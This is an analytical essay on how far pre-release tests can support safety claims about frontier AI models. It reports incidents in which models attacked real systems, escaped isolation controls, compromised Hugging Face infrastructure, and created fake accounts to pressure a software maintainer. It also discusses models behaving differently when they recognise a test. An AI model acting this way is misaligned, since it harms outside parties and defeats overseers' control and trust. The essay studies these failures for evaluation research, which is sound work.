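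The increase is a warning, but its meaning is unclear. The model might refuse a dangerous request, do a task more carefully or just mention that the scenario looks artificial. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The scores also depend on whether the tools find the right pattern and the judge interprets it correctly.

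A more direct test is to suppress the pattern and run the scenario again, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In a simple version of the method, researchers represent the pattern as a direction v of length 1 and remove it from the model's internal values h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If harmful behaviour becomes more common, the model's good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test. If nothing changes, either awareness had little effect or the researchers didn't remove all of it. The edit can also damage the model's general abilities, so researchers need to compare it with removing random directions, for the same reason that DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches as well as hospital markers. Even a clear result applies only to the scenarios the researchers tested.

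### The testing incidents of 2026

In several tests in 2026, models attacked real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by Anthropic, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

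The false instructions explain part of this behaviour, but Anthropic still judged it misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

Mythos 5's conduct in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. In July, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks. It says the incident caused no harm. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

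*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario with changes. When testers told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. A belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the attacks, unless the model didn't believe what it was told. When testers asked about the attack separately, the model often said it would be harmful. A written test of its ethical judgement would not have revealed the problem, because the model could give the right answer and still act against it.

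Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may have recognised the scenario. Testers could separate the two explanations by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and checking whether the attack rate rises again.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar incident. Models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards so it could measure the models' full abilities, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

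These incidents show that a capable agent can do harm during the test itself. This hazard was absent from the earlier cases, such as the runway detector, which engineers could test safely on stored images. Containment for a capable agent therefore has to work before developers know how the model behaves.

### From the incidents to the risk rating

Anthropic's ratings show how the incidents affected its risk assessment.

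| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| June | Misaligned behaviour of Mythos 5 low, similar to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 24 July | Alignment risk of Fable 5 "very low" |
| August | Risk report: risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low rather than very low |
| 1 September | Same rating for Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | Same rating for Opus 5.5 |

The June assessment came from Anthropic's automated audit, and Anthropic published it with the release of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives the July rating, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives the later one. Anthropic began disclosing the incidents on 30 July and says the lower confidence in August reflects increased uncertainty after those disclosures.

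Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so the audit had given a reassuring result for a model that later attacked real systems. The new rating also applied to Mythos 5.1, a cautious choice given that it did better than Mythos 5 in the audit. Failures in an old model are a good reason to distrust the tests that missed them, even though an aviation team could not use the old model's test results to approve a new one.

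The change did not stop later releases. An outsider can't tell from the terms "low" and "very low" how much more evidence would have changed the decision, as they could from a maximum number of failures per flight hour.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) gives two reasons for stronger safeguards: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported a pause in frontier training. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It has since resumed frontier training, without live internet access.

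In another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model after it got around restrictions during long tasks, and built new tests from such incidents. Anthropic seems to have done something similar, since the Mythos 5.2 card includes a test of whether the model publishes harmful content to public software repositories. These tests guard against a known failure coming back, but a good score means little if developers also trained the new model on similar scenarios. A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training and how its honeypot test related to training and the Hugging Face incident. Readers need this information to judge whether a test was held out from training.

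### Does the evidence support a safety claim?

Developers are cautious about what their tests can prove. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on particular tests, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests. OpenAI similarly warned in the Astra card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

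OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes turning these documents into full safety cases as an aspiration. It expects that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The proposal would require the safety argument earlier than aviation does, which makes sense for a model that can cause harm before its training ends.

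Mowshowitz calls the risk judgements for Mythos 5.2 "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers data and then decides by impression. But Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good and tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment. The main disagreement is over a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic supported its decision on Opus 5.5 partly with internal measures showing that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In a later report that Mowshowitz cites, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. If the limit is a doubling, an analyst making a conservative safety assessment would use the upper end of that range and could not conclude that Anthropic was below the limit.

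Evidence from pre-release tests is strongest for comparing models on the same tests, and for claims that a model lacks a particular ability, provided testers have tried hard to bring it out. It is weak for claims about rare harmful behaviour in use, because testers do not have a representative sample of real use and cannot be sure the model behaves the same way outside the test. The case for release therefore has to rely heavily on containment, safeguards and monitoring, which also need testing.

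More independent testing would help with some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Unlike readers of a system card, outside assessors with this access can check whether a test was held out and whether a monitor works, but they still have no list of the situations the model will encounter after release.
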